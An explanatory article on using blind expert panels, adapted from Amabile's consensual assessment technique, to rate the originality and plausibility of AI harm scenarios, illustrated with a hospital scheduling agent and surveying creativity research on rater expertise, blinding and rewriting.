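# Blind Expert Rating of Originality and Plausibility in Generated Harm Scenarios

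## What is being judged and why experts are asked

Blind expert rating is a way of comparing methods for imagining how AI systems could cause harm. Researchers gather scenarios produced by two or more methods, remove anything that would reveal which method produced each one, and ask people who know the field to score them one by one. The raters score originality, meaning how far a scenario departs from what is already known or expected, and plausibility, meaning whether it could happen by the steps described. The procedure comes from creativity research, where psychologists have long had to grade work that has no correct answer, such as poems and inventions.

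### Harm scenarios and the gaps in existing lists

A harm scenario is a short description of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm, including who or what causes it and through which steps. Suppose a hospital plans to use an AI agent to manage appointments. The agent would read referrals, message patients and move bookings with little supervision. In one scenario, whenever somebody cancels, the agent texts everyone on the waiting list and gives the slot to whoever replies first. Patients who rarely look at a phone, many of them old, keep losing out, and a few learn months late that they have cancer. "Unfair treatment of patients" is not a scenario, because it names a kind of harm without describing how it happens. A reader can dispute each step of the full scenario, and the hospital can act on it, for instance by making the agent rank patients by clinical urgency before it sends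 any texts.

People who build or assess AI systems usually start with taxonomies, which sort known harms into categories, and databases of past incidents. According to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), one of the most widely used taxonomies comes from the AI company DeepMind and has six groups, including misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harms. An assessor with these taxonomies and databases will remember to ask whether the hospital's agent could leak patient records.

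The lists are incomplete. La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* that an incident database holds only harms that someone observed, reported and made public, and that a taxonomy built from published research reflects the researchers' interests. Both miss slow harms. If booking clerks leave the work to an agent for five years, they may forget which clinics can fit in an urgent patient, but nothing happens on any single day that a database would record. La Malfa and colleagues compared their own taxonomy of workplace risks with ten established classifications and found that eight had no category for operational failures, such as an agent bringing an organisation's work to a halt. They did the mapping themselves and had a new taxonomy to recommend, but the gap is wide enough to take seriously.

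Systems also cause harms beyond where the people checking them tend to look. *AHA!* (Buçinca, Pham et al., 2023) describes the British government's attempt in 2020 to predict school-leavers' grades with an algorithm after exams were cancelled because of the pandemic. About 40% of students received lower grades than expected, and poorer students fared worst. A check for biased predictions might have caught this, but probably not the effect on universities, which had to rearrange their resources when admission numbers came out wrong.

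Regulators now expect developers to do some of this imagining. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* the clearest account to date of how the EU expects developers to test for foreseeable harms. Companies that sign up to the chapter commit to listing large-scale risks that could stem from their model, writing scenarios for each risk they identify, and doing open-ended testing for unexpected behaviours. The commitment specifies the number of scenarios and their level of detail only as "appropriate".

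### How people and models produce scenarios

A scenario's generation method is the procedure that produced it. The simplest is a workshop, in which a few people sit in a room and start with a blank sheet. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, drew on eight such workshops about chatbot companions. In sessions lasting an hour and three quarters, 45 AI practitioners, working in groups of four to seven, came up with a total of 244 risks. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026), in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, describe two well-known weaknesses of workshops. People lose ideas while waiting for others to finish speaking, and they keep odd ideas to themselves because they fear the group's judgment. Participants also tend to anchor on risks they already know, such as privacy and security, and can spend most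 of their energy on those.

Structured foresight exercises aim to help people think beyond the obvious. Govers and colleagues chose two that companies already use for risk assessment. In a Futures Wheel, a team writes a trend in the middle of a page and asks what would happen next. The answers form the first ring, and the team asks the same question of each answer to build the second ring, then the third. If the trend is "an AI agent books every appointment", the first ring might include "the hospital closes its telephone desk", and the second "patients who cannot text turn up at the emergency department instead". In Empathy Mapping, the team picks someone whom the system affects and describes what that person sees, hears, says, does, thinks and feels.

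Researchers also prompt language models to write scenarios in bulk. Buçinca and colleagues built a grid that paired the people a system might affect with the mistakes it might make. They turned each cell into an unfinished story, such as "imagine you are a job applicant whom the system wrongly rejected; you may be harmed because", and had both paid crowd workers and the model GPT-3 write endings. They did this for five imagined uses of AI and collected 4,113 endings. La Malfa and colleagues gave a model 2,078 descriptions of real job tasks from a US government database, asked for up to five risks per task, and received 8,356 scenarios. Zhou and colleagues gave each simulated stakeholder, such as a parent or a pharmacist, its own copy of a model, and passed the risks that one copy produced to others along a network.

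Producing scenarios in such volume does not guarantee breadth. A model asked only for AI risks often returns generic concerns such as bias and privacy, as tired workshop participants do. None of the 8,356 scenarios in La Malfa and colleagues' study fell under geopolitical and security risks, a category they had to build from recorded incidents. Many projects therefore mix methods. Zhou and colleagues, for example, gave some teams a list of model-written risks to read before they began a Futures Wheel. In such a case, the generation method is the whole procedure, including reading the list.

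### Twelve scenarios against forty

The hospital managers try two methods of finding ways the scheduling agent could cause harm. A workshop of clerks, nurses and software staff spends an afternoon on the question and lists 12 scenarios. A language model prompted with the same question lists 40. The managers then want to know which method did better.

The number of scenarios does not settle which list is better, since the model's 40 may include the same harm in several wordings, and the model would have produced 80 if the prompt had asked for 80. The organisers' own impression is no more reliable, because they know which list came from the workshop and which from the model, and they probably hoped for one result or the other. An organiser who attended the workshop will also read its 12 scenarios with the discussion in mind and fill in steps that nobody wrote down. What seems new to the organisers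 also depends on what they have read. A manager who has never opened an incident database may think half the model's list is new when a specialist would find it familiar.

Harms that have not happened have no answer key to check scenarios against. By contrast, a tester who hides ten faults in a program can count how many a method finds. Waiting to see which harms occur does not solve the problem. If the hospital reads the scenario about text messages and changes the agent's rules, the harm never occurs, so some of the best scenarios will look like false alarms. Other scenarios may take ten years to come true, or may depend on a kind of system that nobody has built yet.

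An existing list of harms can partly substitute for the missing answer key. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) draws a taxonomy of harms entirely from social media users' own accounts and compares it with the MIT AI Risk taxonomy, which experts compiled. The users' accounts covered the well-documented harms of people's dealings with AI but missed abstract ones such as the concentration of power. This comparison fairly tests whether a method overlooks harms that experts already know, but it gives no credit for finding harms the experts' list lacks, which is the purpose of the search.

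Removing the obviously bad entries does not help an assessor much either. Buçinca and colleagues counted a harm as meaningful if it made sense, described an actual harm and fitted the use of AI in question. Only 288 of the 4,113 entries, or 7%, failed, and the test gives no reason to prefer any of the remaining 3,825 to another. Several of the responsible-AI professionals they interviewed worried that the tool might turn thinking up harms into reading through them. One project manager described an older problem that a longer list does not solve: "it is not clear how well we have covered all of the potential harms."

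### Original and plausible

If nobody can check the lists against the truth, somebody has to judge them, and judges need criteria. Psychologists who study creativity typically define a creative product as one that is both original and effective. Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out this definition in *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012) and traced the idea back to the psychologist Morris Stein in 1953. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, called some version of it by far the most common in the field.

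Experts rate plausibility as well as originality because originality alone would let in what Immanuel Kant called "original nonsense", a phrase that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) cites as an early form of the same idea. *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (Kim and Runco, 2026) gives two examples: an aeroplane made of cinder blocks is original but useless, while a reinvented wheel is useful but not original. A scenario in which the scheduling agent texts one patient's details to another is plausible but unoriginal, since it could happen tomorrow and is on every checklist. A scenario in which the agent persuades surgeons to operate on healthy people so that no operating theatre stands empty is more original, since few lists include it. It is also less plausible, because surgeons examine their patients first and the scenario does not explain how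 the agent gets around that.

"Effective" is an awkward word for a harm scenario, though. Kim and Runco explain it as utility, fit or value, and it is hard to see what value a late cancer diagnosis would have. Philosophers have run into a similar problem with ingenious frauds and methods of torture, which seem creative without being good. One reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Berys Gaut, is that a creative thing need only be good of its kind. By that standard, plausibility can replace effectiveness, because a harm scenario is a kind of warning, and a warning about something that could not happen is a bad one.

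The swap loses something, because a scenario can be plausible and still be trivial, or describe a harm that nobody can prevent. La Malfa and colleagues therefore had their raters score usefulness and actionability as well as plausibility, and Zhou and colleagues added severity. Calling a scenario plausible also claims less than calling it likely. For example, the agent might misread a date format and cancel a month of kidney clinics. Perhaps that would happen in only one hospital in a thousand, but each step holds, and an assessor would want to know about it. Judges can often tell whether the steps of an unprecedented event hold together, even when they could only guess at its probability.

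### What a judge needs to know

Originality depends on what an idea is compared with. The philosopher Margaret Boden distinguishes ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A nurse at the workshop who works out alone that text messages favour the young has been creative in the first sense, even if researchers described the same harm years ago. But a hospital that wants to extend its lists has little use for ideas that are already in those lists or in the wider literature. The nurse is in a poor position to judge whether an idea is already there, compared with someone who reads the literature on AI harms for a living.

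Judging plausibility takes a different kind of knowledge. Whether an agent could push an urgent referral down the queue depends on what the booking software permits and who checks the queue each morning, which a booking clerk knows and an AI ethicist generally does not. La Malfa and colleagues recruited 45 workers from ten occupations, each of whom rated ten scenarios about their own job, while Zhou and colleagues recruited five AI specialists who regularly write assessments of AI systems. The workers are probably better at judging whether a scenario could happen, and the specialists at judging whether it is new. A study that uses only one of these groups is therefore probably weaker on one of its two ratings.

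Experts can also make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues report a novelty score of 5 out of 5 for the risk that people come to rely on a companion chatbot at the expense of their social lives, although they note that earlier work had documented this harm. A hospital that trusted one expert's score could choose the wrong method because of a single mistake like this. Creativity researchers guard against this by having panel members rate the same products independently and relying on the ratings only where the members broadly agree. The psychologist Teresa Amabile named this procedure the consensual assessment technique.

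## The consensual assessment technique and its use on harm scenarios

Amabile devised the technique because existing measures did not suit her question, which was how people's surroundings affect what they make. In *Perspectives on the Social Psychology of Creativity*, she recalls that when she was a graduate student in the mid-1970s, the most prominent research compared celebrated architects, mathematicians and writers with their less accomplished peers. Most creativity tests brought out differences between individuals, which were noise for her purpose. Other researchers had asked judges to rate finished work, but they usually gave the judges a definition of creativity or trained them to agree, so the judges' agreement proved little.

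In a 1982 paper, Teresa Amabile defined a product as creative to the extent that people familiar with the field, judging independently, agree that it is.

### Amabile's procedure

Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, write that the researcher first gives every participant the same open-ended task. In Amabile's collage task, each person gets cardboard, glue and coloured paper shapes, and has about 15 minutes to make a design that feels silly. Almost anyone can do this, so artistic training matters less than it would in a painting task.

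The researcher then recruits judges who know the field well enough to have formed their own sense of what is good in it. The judges don't need to be able to produce such work themselves. Each works alone, without training, set criteria or discussion. *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products* (Baer, Kaufman and Gentile, 2004) reprints the instructions from an earlier study of children's stories, which told judges that what creativity meant to them could "remain a mystery" and that they did not need to defend their choices.

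Judges score the pieces relative to one another, because every student's collage would get the lowest mark next to the best work in a museum. Each judge sees the pieces in a different random order, since with a shared order, tiredness towards the end would push all the scores the same way and look like agreement. When the task is new, judges also rate other qualities, such as technical skill and visual appeal, so that the researcher can check that the creativity scores do not just reflect how well made the pieces are. In the collage studies, creativity scores rose with originality scores but usually had little to do with technical skill. Finally, the researcher calculates how consistently the judges scored and averages their scores only if consistency reaches a threshold, usually .70, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

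Researchers follow these steps loosely. In *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries (2019) found one study in which two judges rated 439 engineering designs and another in which 134 members of the public rated two mobile phones. Rating scales ranged from three to ten points, and researchers often gave no reason for their choice. Some trained their judges and let them discuss practice ratings. In one data set, each judge seems to have scored more than 3,500 responses, although Cseh and Jeffries knew of no study of how many pieces a person can usefully compare. So if researchers report using the technique on harm scenarios, readers still need to know who the judges were, how many scenarios each judge read and what instructions they received.

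### Who can judge

Amabile at first called for experts but later accepted people familiar with the field. How familiar they must be depends on the work. In one of her early studies, psychologists, art teachers and artists rated collages by 22 girls aged seven to eleven. Cseh and Jeffries report a consistency of .73 among the psychologists and .88 among the art teachers, which both pass the threshold. But the psychologists' scores had a correlation of only .44 with the artists' scores (1 would mean that the two sets of scores rose and fell together exactly, and 0 that they were unrelated). The psychologists agreed fairly well with one another, but they were not judging quite the same thing as the artists.

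The gap between expert and nonexpert raters was wider for poetry. In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) asked 10 published poets and 106 students to rate 205 short science-fiction poems. Consistency was .83 among the poets and .94 among the students. The students' figure was higher only because adding judges raises the coefficient, and the estimate for a panel of ten students was .58. The two groups' scores correlated at only .22, so even the full group of students was not measuring what the poets meant by creativity.

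Students did better with short stories. Kaufman, Baer and Cole (2009), in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique*, found a correlation of .71 between students and professional writers, perhaps because more students read fiction than poetry. Small panels of students were still unreliable, with an estimated consistency of .53 for ten of them against .92 for the ten writers. (Cseh and Jeffries give the .53 as the result for the poems.)

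Experts are scarce and expensive, so researchers have also tried "quasi-experts", people with some experience but no standing in the field. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2013) had 41 quasi-experts, including English teachers and students of creativity research, rate the same stories. Their scores correlated at .89 with the professional writers'. Agreement with the experts was weaker in the second half of the study, in which 15 professional engineers, 31 first-year engineering students and 274 psychology students rated pictures of five mousetraps. On overall creativity, the engineering students' scores correlated at .52 with the engineers' and .96 with the psychology students'. This result fits the idea that quasi-experts are weaker substitutes in technical fields, although five traps is a very small sample and first-year students have had little engineering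 training.

Graduate students who work on AI safety are the obvious quasi-experts for harm scenarios. But judging whether an agent could cancel a clinic is probably more like assessing a mousetrap than reading a story. A research team that relies on students should therefore have specialists rate some of the same scenarios and compare the scores.

### Fitting the steps to scenarios

Several of Amabile's steps need only small changes. The methods being compared must use the same question. If the hospital asks its workshop about the scheduling agent but prompts the language model about AI in medicine generally, the ratings will partly reflect the difference between the questions.

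However, judges can agree even when the works vary more than her collage task allowed. Baer and his co-authors had 13 judges rate stories, personal narratives and poems that American eighth-graders had written for many different school assignments. Consistency ranged from .87 for the poems to .96 for the narratives, which is high for such studies. Baer and his co-authors attribute this to an unusually wide range of quality, which makes good work easier to tell from bad. Judges will probably agree less about a set of scenarios if someone has already removed the weak ones.

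The extra ratings need different labels for scenarios. Writing quality is the most likely to distort the other scores, since a language model usually writes clean sentences, while a nurse may write a hurried note. If judges also rate how clearly each scenario is written, the organisers can check whether the originality scores merely reflect the quality of the writing.

Scoring relative to the sample causes more trouble. It suits originality when two methods' scenarios are pooled and the organisers only want to know which method did better. The judges of the poems had instructions to place roughly equal numbers at each of six levels. If judges rated plausibility this way, they would have to give about a sixth of the scenarios the top mark even if none of them could happen. A hospital deciding which scenarios to act on needs to know whether the steps in each one would work, regardless of how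 it compares with the others.

### Can a whole panel be wrong?

Hennessey and colleagues argue that when suitable judges using this technique agree, their ratings are valid "by definition". They compare creativity to physical attractiveness, which also depends on the people judging and on their time and place. If every competent poet finds a poem stale, no other fact about the poem could show that it is fresh.

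On this argument, expert consensus can define what is creative, but it is only evidence about what could happen. Suppose ten judges read the scenario in which the scheduling agent misreads a date format and cancels a month of kidney clinics. All ten give it the lowest plausibility score because they believe the booking software asks a clerk to confirm any mass cancellation. If the software doesn't do this, all ten are wrong, and their agreement makes the mistake look well supported.

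Originality is partly a matter of fact too. Ten experts could all give top marks for originality to a harm that is already documented, as one expert did with reliance on companion chatbots, and a literature search would show that they were wrong. Consensus can settle how far a scenario departs from expectations, once the judges know what others have already written. Not all researchers who use the technique accept that agreement is enough. In their study of poems, Kaufman and colleagues warn that even expert judges may apply unsuitable standards, misunderstand the instructions or have an agenda.

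Agreement can also be good evidence about facts. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012) cites a NASA project in which amateur astronomers marked craters on photographs of Mars. The average of their coordinates matched the scientists' findings. Averaging works here because some people click too far left and others too far right, so their errors tend to cancel out.

In the mousetrap study, participants rated how well each trap would work as well as its overall creativity, and the psychology students' scores for how well the traps would work had a correlation of .79 with the engineers'. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people may need very little technical knowledge to recognise whether a device will work. But nobody tested the traps, so the result shows that the students agreed with the engineers, not that either group was right. The finding also may not apply to harm scenarios,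 because a picture of a mousetrap shows most of the mechanism, whereas a paragraph about a scheduling agent leaves out its permission settings.

Judges' mistakes about AI systems will not always cancel out. Working alone stops judges from copying one another, but they may still make the same mistakes if they have all read the same papers or share an outdated idea of what agents can do. These shared mistakes could also bias the comparison between methods. Judges are most likely to misjudge unfamiliar mechanisms, and a more inventive method will produce more of them. If judges tend to dismiss the unfamiliar, that method's scenarios will get lower plausibility ratings than they deserve.

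A weaker form of the argument therefore holds. A panel's plausibility score is an estimate that deserves more trust when the judges have first-hand knowledge from different sources, and a direct test should override it. For example, the hospital can enter the awkward date format into a copy of its booking system. If the clinics disappear, the ten low scores no longer matter. Few scenarios can be tested this easily from start to finish, but many include a step that can be tested this way.

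### How psychologists score harmful ideas

The nearest precedent is research on malevolent creativity, in which psychologists study how people think up original ways to do deliberate harm. Participants typically read about someone who is treated unfairly and list possible responses. The researchers then score the responses for originality and harmfulness.

Studies measure originality in different ways. In *Creative, Antagonistic, and Angry*, the same four raters scored originality and malevolence on four-point scales, with consistencies of .91 and .88 respectively. *The inhibitory effect of moral emotions on malevolent creativity* measured originality by rarity instead. An idea earned two points if it made up no more than 1% of the responses, one point up to 5%, and nothing above that. Scoring by rarity needs no expert opinion, but it would give full marks to a well-known harm that only one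 participant mentioned.

Linnell and Reiter-Palmon (2026), in *Cognitive underpinnings of malevolent creativity*, adapted Amabile's technique and used two separate teams of three raters. One team scored originality (consistency .79), and the other scored each idea from very benevolent to very malevolent (consistency .76). An idea counted as malevolently creative if it averaged above the midpoint on both scales, and only 13 of the 155 participants produced one. The use of separate teams is worth copying because a rater who gives both scores may rate an idea as more original simply because it is shocking.

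The same researchers had to drop a second story, about a nurse on an understaffed ward, from their main analysis. The raters could not decide whether a response such as a walkout would endanger or protect patients, and their scores clustered at the neutral midpoint even after retraining. AI systems often have similarly mixed effects. The agent that offers cancelled slots by text message helps patients who check their phones regularly and harms those who rarely do, so a judge needs to know whose harm the scenario is about.

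This research is only a partial precedent for the task. Linnell and Reiter-Palmon define malevolent creativity as intentional harm through "novel and effective means", but their raters did not score whether an idea would work. The other two scoring schemes also lack a plausibility rating, though they show how to score originality separately from harmfulness.

### Open criteria or a rubric

Amabile left creativity undefined partly because she doubted that anyone could list its final criteria, and partly because whoever writes the list influences the result. If the organisers write in their rubric that an original scenario should involve several institutions, the judges will readily agree about which scenarios do, and a method that happens to produce such scenarios will win. Kaufman and Baer argue that experts who must follow guidelines from outside their field are no longer contributing their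 expertise. Open criteria also leave room for originality that the organisers did not foresee, which is what they hope to find.

That case is weaker for plausibility. One judge may take the word to mean "likely", another "the steps hold together" and a third "I have seen something similar". Averaging their scores would combine answers to three different questions. The technique also relies on judges who have absorbed shared standards over years in a field. Poets have done so, but few people have spent years reading AI harm scenarios. For tasks with no obvious experts, such as writing captions for photographs, Kaufman and Baer advise researchers to treat the validity of the ratings as more tentative.

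Calibrating non-experts is a compromise between using experts and using untrained judges. Psychologists Dollinger and Shafran showed five non-artists a set of drawings together with the scores that experts had given them. The five then rated 20 new drawings, and their scores correlated at about .9 with those of five artists. Hennessey and colleagues accept this method for non-expert judges, while Kaufman and Baer say that it is no longer the consensual assessment technique. Calibration would be hard to use on harm scenarios because someone would first need a set of scenarios with trustworthy scores. The new judges would adopt any mistakes about plausibility in those scores.

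The better compromise is probably to give judges of plausibility an explicit definition and let judges of originality use their own standards, after telling them what to compare the scenarios with, such as published lists of harms. This mostly follows Amabile's rules for originality but departs from them for plausibility, and a research team that does it should report the change.

### When no judge knows enough

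Judging plausibility can require knowledge of the AI system, of the place where the harm would occur and of how attackers behave. For example, a scenario might describe touts who use software to answer the agent's text messages instantly, collect the cancelled slots and sell them. An engineer can tell whether the agent would accept such replies. A booking clerk knows whether a stranger could turn up and use somebody else's appointment. A fraud investigator can judge whether touts would find the scheme worth the effort.

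Expertise in one of these areas does not guarantee competence in another. Kaufman and Baer point out that an authority on haiku may be a poor judge of sonnets, and that an eminent poet may be less suited to judging children's poems than someone who knows children's writing. They also describe a study of children's musical compositions in which teachers agreed with one another but three composers did not, so the researcher could not use the composers' ratings. People who build AI agents may likewise be worse judges than people who assess those agents.

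Hardly anyone will know all three areas. If every judge still scores the whole scenario, the average mixes knowledge with guesswork. Suppose four judges give the touts scenario 4 out of 5. The fifth works at the reception desk, knows that staff check every patient's identity, and gives it 1. The average is 3.4, so the one informed score has lowered it by only 0.6. Readers could tell from a low agreement figure that something was wrong, but not which judge was right.

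One remedy is to split each scenario into steps, ask specialists to score only the steps they understand, and treat the scenario as no more plausible than its least plausible step. This takes time and may leave some steps with only one judge, whose scores can't be checked against anyone else's. A quicker remedy is to let judges decline to answer and to give them all the same short description of the agent's permissions and the hospital's routines. The description gives judges facts without changing their standards. It helps less when judges lack knowledge of attackers, who change their methods once they learn what the defences are.

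A hospital with ten judges would probably do better to split them by expertise than to have all ten score both originality and plausibility. Five who follow the research on AI harms could score originality, and five from engineering, the booking office and fraud prevention could score plausibility.

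## Preparing the scenarios and hiding their source

The hospital managers' two lists look very different. The clerks and nurses wrote theirs on sticky notes, in half-sentences full of ward slang, while the language model wrote tidy paragraphs with titles such as "Erosion of Equitable Access". If the managers handed over both lists unedited, every judge would quickly know which scenarios came from the workshop. Blinding means hiding each scenario's source from the judges, along with any hint of which method the organisers expect to win. Hiding the source takes a lot of editing, and each edit can change what the judges are supposed to assess.

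### What a label does to a score

People rate the same work differently depending on who they think made it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment with 565 people in which researchers presented identical paintings as either "AI-generated" or "human-created". The AI label lowered ratings of liking, beauty, meaning and novelty, the last of which is closest to originality. A human label may raise ratings more than an AI label lowers them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants gave a commenter an average rating of 3.91 under a human label, 3.15 under an AI label and 3.11 with no label.

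Suspicion about a scenario's source seems to matter most in a mixed set. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier study in which people read Airbnb profiles written by humans but attributed to either a human or an AI. The AI attribution lowered trust only when readers believed the set contained both human-written and AI-written profiles. A panel comparing a workshop's scenarios with a model's also reads a mixed set. The organisers should therefore tell judges that the scenarios come from "several methods" and withhold the details until the ratings are in.

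None of these experiments used harm scenarios, and specialists who think highly of AI might favour the model instead. Blinding protects against bias in either direction. People who attended the workshop can't be judges, because they would recognise its scenarios even if they were reworded. A hospital with only a few booking clerks may therefore struggle to find enough judges.

### Splitting and merging entries

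The editor first looks for entries that contain more than one scenario. Suppose one sticky note reads "double-books clinics, also leaves HIV clinic reminders on shared voicemail". The editor splits this note because either harm could happen without the other, and a judge who found one familiar and the other new could only give a rating somewhere in between. Suppose another note describes how double-booking makes the clerks distrust the agent and keep a paper diary, which then contradicts the agent's. That note should stay whole, because the separate steps are on every list and its originality lies in how one leads to the next. In *When ChatGPT is gone*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) similarly extracted separate ideas from students' lists of unusual uses for everyday objects but kept the students' answers to product-development problems whole.

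Merging duplicates comes next. Without it, judges would read the same harm in five wordings and might find it less original each time. The editor writes one version and records every method that produced it, so that its score later counts for all of them. (Duplicates also inflate a method's total, which is a separate problem.)

For long lists, researchers usually use a program to find likely duplicates. It turns each text into a series of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then measures how close each pair is. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had a model propose 4,000 research ideas on each topic and treated two ideas as duplicates if their similarity reached 0.8, where 1 is the maximum. Removing the duplicates left only about 5% of the ideas.

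They chose that threshold by looking at pairs of research ideas, and it may not suit harm scenarios. Such a program would probably rate "patients miss appointments because the agent misreads dates" and "patients miss appointments because the agent texts their old numbers" as very similar, but a hospital would fix them in different ways. A person should check each merge and confirm it only when the cause, the steps and the people harmed are the same.

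Matching can also remove too many scenarios, so those without a match have to stay in the pool. Zhou and colleagues manually checked more than 1,000 possible matches between practitioners' risks and those from their simulated stakeholders. They then based their evaluation on the 108 of the 244 practitioners' risks that had a match. Risks that only the simulated stakeholders had found therefore could not count in their favor, although the system was meant to find risks that people overlook.

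### Why presentation matters

Even without labels, presentation changes how creative an idea seems. Kudrowitz, Te and Wallace (2012), in *The influence of sketch quality on perception of product-idea creativity*, had four people of differing skill sketch the same four ideas for a toaster, and 360 reviewers ranked the ideas for creativity. An idea was 2.3 times more likely to rank first when reviewers saw it in the best sketch. With text, human raters tend to score longer responses as more creative, according to *Investigating age-related differences in semantic control mechanisms involved in creative cognition*.

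*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) examines how much an answer's originality score depends on its level of detail. The study used 4,813 answers to a standard test that asks for unusual uses of a shoe or a fork, some written by 81 psychology students and the rest by ChatGPT-4o. A full answer might explain how to fill a shoe with sand, pebbles and a toothpick rake, while its core idea is just "portable Zen garden".

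GPT-4o gave its own full answers an average originality score of 3.49 out of 5, but only 2.06 when it judged just the core ideas. The students' answers lost only about 0.3 points, so the model's answers fell from first place to the same level as those of the less original half of the students.

Two trained human judges, who did not know where the answers came from, had scored the full versions. Their averages were 1.99 for the model, 1.96 for the less original half of the students and 2.11 for the more original half. Because they gave the great majority of answers a 2, any difference would have been hard to detect. They did not score the core ideas, so the fall from 3.49 to 2.06 shows only how one language-model judge responds to detail. Human experts may respond less, and Domanti and colleagues call for research on whether detail sways human raters too. It is also unclear whether the sand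 and the rake were padding or made the idea original.

Polished writing does not always raise scores. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, had a model rewrite people's product ideas in its own style, and potential customers were no more willing to buy the products. Some ideas could still have gained from the rewriting while others lost, leaving the average unchanged. This matters little if the hospital only wants to compare two averages, but it matters more if the managers use individual scores to decide which scenarios to act on.

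### Rewriting to one template

The usual precaution is to rewrite every scenario to the same template and length. For the scheduling agent, 50 to 70 words could cover what the agent does, what follows step by step, and whom it harms. Here is a nurse's note before and after rewriting:

> Before: interpreter thing again!! bot moves pt to earlier slot, interpreter's on the other system so doesn't move. Dr "manages" w/ the daughter. consent?? (Dee's seen temps do this)

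> After: The agent moves a patient who speaks little English to an earlier appointment. Staff book interpreters in a separate system that the agent cannot see, so the interpreter still arrives at the old time. The doctor goes ahead with the patient's daughter translating. The patient agrees to a procedure she does not understand.

The edited version removes the abbreviations and Dee, since both would reveal that the scenario came from the nurse, but keeps the separate booking system. A careless editor might have shortened it to "the agent overlooks patients' language needs", which would turn an unusual scenario into a familiar one. The last sentence adds too much, however. The nurse wrote only "consent??", and the editor worked out a harm from it. A stricter version would say that the patient's consent may not be valid. Removing Dee also leaves out the fact that temporary staff already make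 this mistake, which a judge of plausibility would like to know.

Besides names and slang, a method's terminology can reveal a scenario's source. A scenario that mentions a "second-ring consequence" obviously came from a Futures Wheel. Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity in Humans and Large Language Models*, faced this problem when they asked people and models to borrow ideas from unrelated things, such as a cactus. They used a language model to shorten all 2,800 ideas to one or two sentences and remove phrases like "like a cactus". One idea was a backpack that uses tiny spines to condense moisture from the air. The rewritten version still collects moisture but omits the spines, so a judge can no longer tell how it works. In a harm scenario, the same kind of rewriting could remove the step on which plausibility depends. The rewriting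 probably did not affect the study's main results, because the models ranked in the same order in a pilot study without it.

The editor should know enough about AI and hospitals to recognise the step that matters, and should not be an organiser, a workshop participant or a judge. An assistant can remove names and shuffle the entries first. This only partly blinds the editor, since the raw wording still shows who wrote what. However, the editor need not know which method the organisers favour. The editor should never add a step, even an obvious one, and should record any change that goes beyond wording.

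A language model can apply the same instructions to every scenario and does not favour any method. But it may fill gaps without being asked, and it makes every text more like the scenarios that the other model wrote. Someone therefore has to compare each rewritten scenario with its original. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026), two annotators compared 320 research ideas with restyled versions and judged that 93.1% had kept their scientific substance. At that rate, three or four of the hospital's 52 entries would change in meaning. The person checking should look for additions as well as losses, because filling gaps would improve a workshop's rough notes the most.

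Organisers can avoid some of this work by giving everyone the template before they start. Govers and colleagues capped their AI tool's suggestions at 10 to 15 words because workshop participants found longer ones disruptive, and the cap also made the two kinds of entry more alike. But a template changes the generation method, and a nurse who has to fill in every step may never write down a useful worry that is only half-formed.

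### Drawing a sample and mixing the methods

Suppose that splitting and merging leave 12 scenarios from the workshop alone, 24 from the model alone and 3 from both. If 39 are too many for busy clinicians to rate, the organisers can draw 12 of the model's 24 at random. Choosing "typical" ones by hand would let the organisers' hopes influence the selection. Each scenario drawn must count twice in the model's average, because it represents two of the 24, while the 3 shared ones count once.

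A random draw may miss the model's best scenario, so organisers who care about the best ones can keep every scenario and divide them among several groups of judges. Liu, Dubova and colleagues split their 2,800 ideas into 100 lists of about 30, each with an even mix of sources, and about ten people rated each idea. That took roughly a thousand members of the public, and few organisers could recruit as many experts.

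The organisers then mix the scenarios from the different methods, because judges who read all the workshop's scenarios first would notice when the subject matter changed. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, mixed 341 ideas from human teams with 4,541 from teams of language models, and five people rated them without knowing the source. Each judge should also get the scenarios in a different random order, as in Amabile's procedure. If every judge had the same order, a scenario that followed a brilliant one could get lower ratings from all of them.

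### Two studies that hid the source of research ideas

Si and colleagues (2024) compared research ideas from 49 experts with ideas from a language model. Both received the same instructions, topics and template, which included a title, problem statement, experiment plan and fallback plan. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and the first author checked that each expert's proposal had kept its content. In a small test, experts could tell the two kinds apart no better than chance (50%). Some of the 79 reviewers had also written ideas, but none reviewed their own. The reviewers rated the model's ideas as more novel and perhaps slightly less feasible.

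This was careful work, but it might have missed improvements that the rewriting made to the human proposals. The first author, who knew which proposals came from people, checked them for lost content. Even with good blinding, reviewers can also misjudge ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) later had 43 researchers carry out ideas from both experts and the model, and the experts' ideas then scored higher on many measures.

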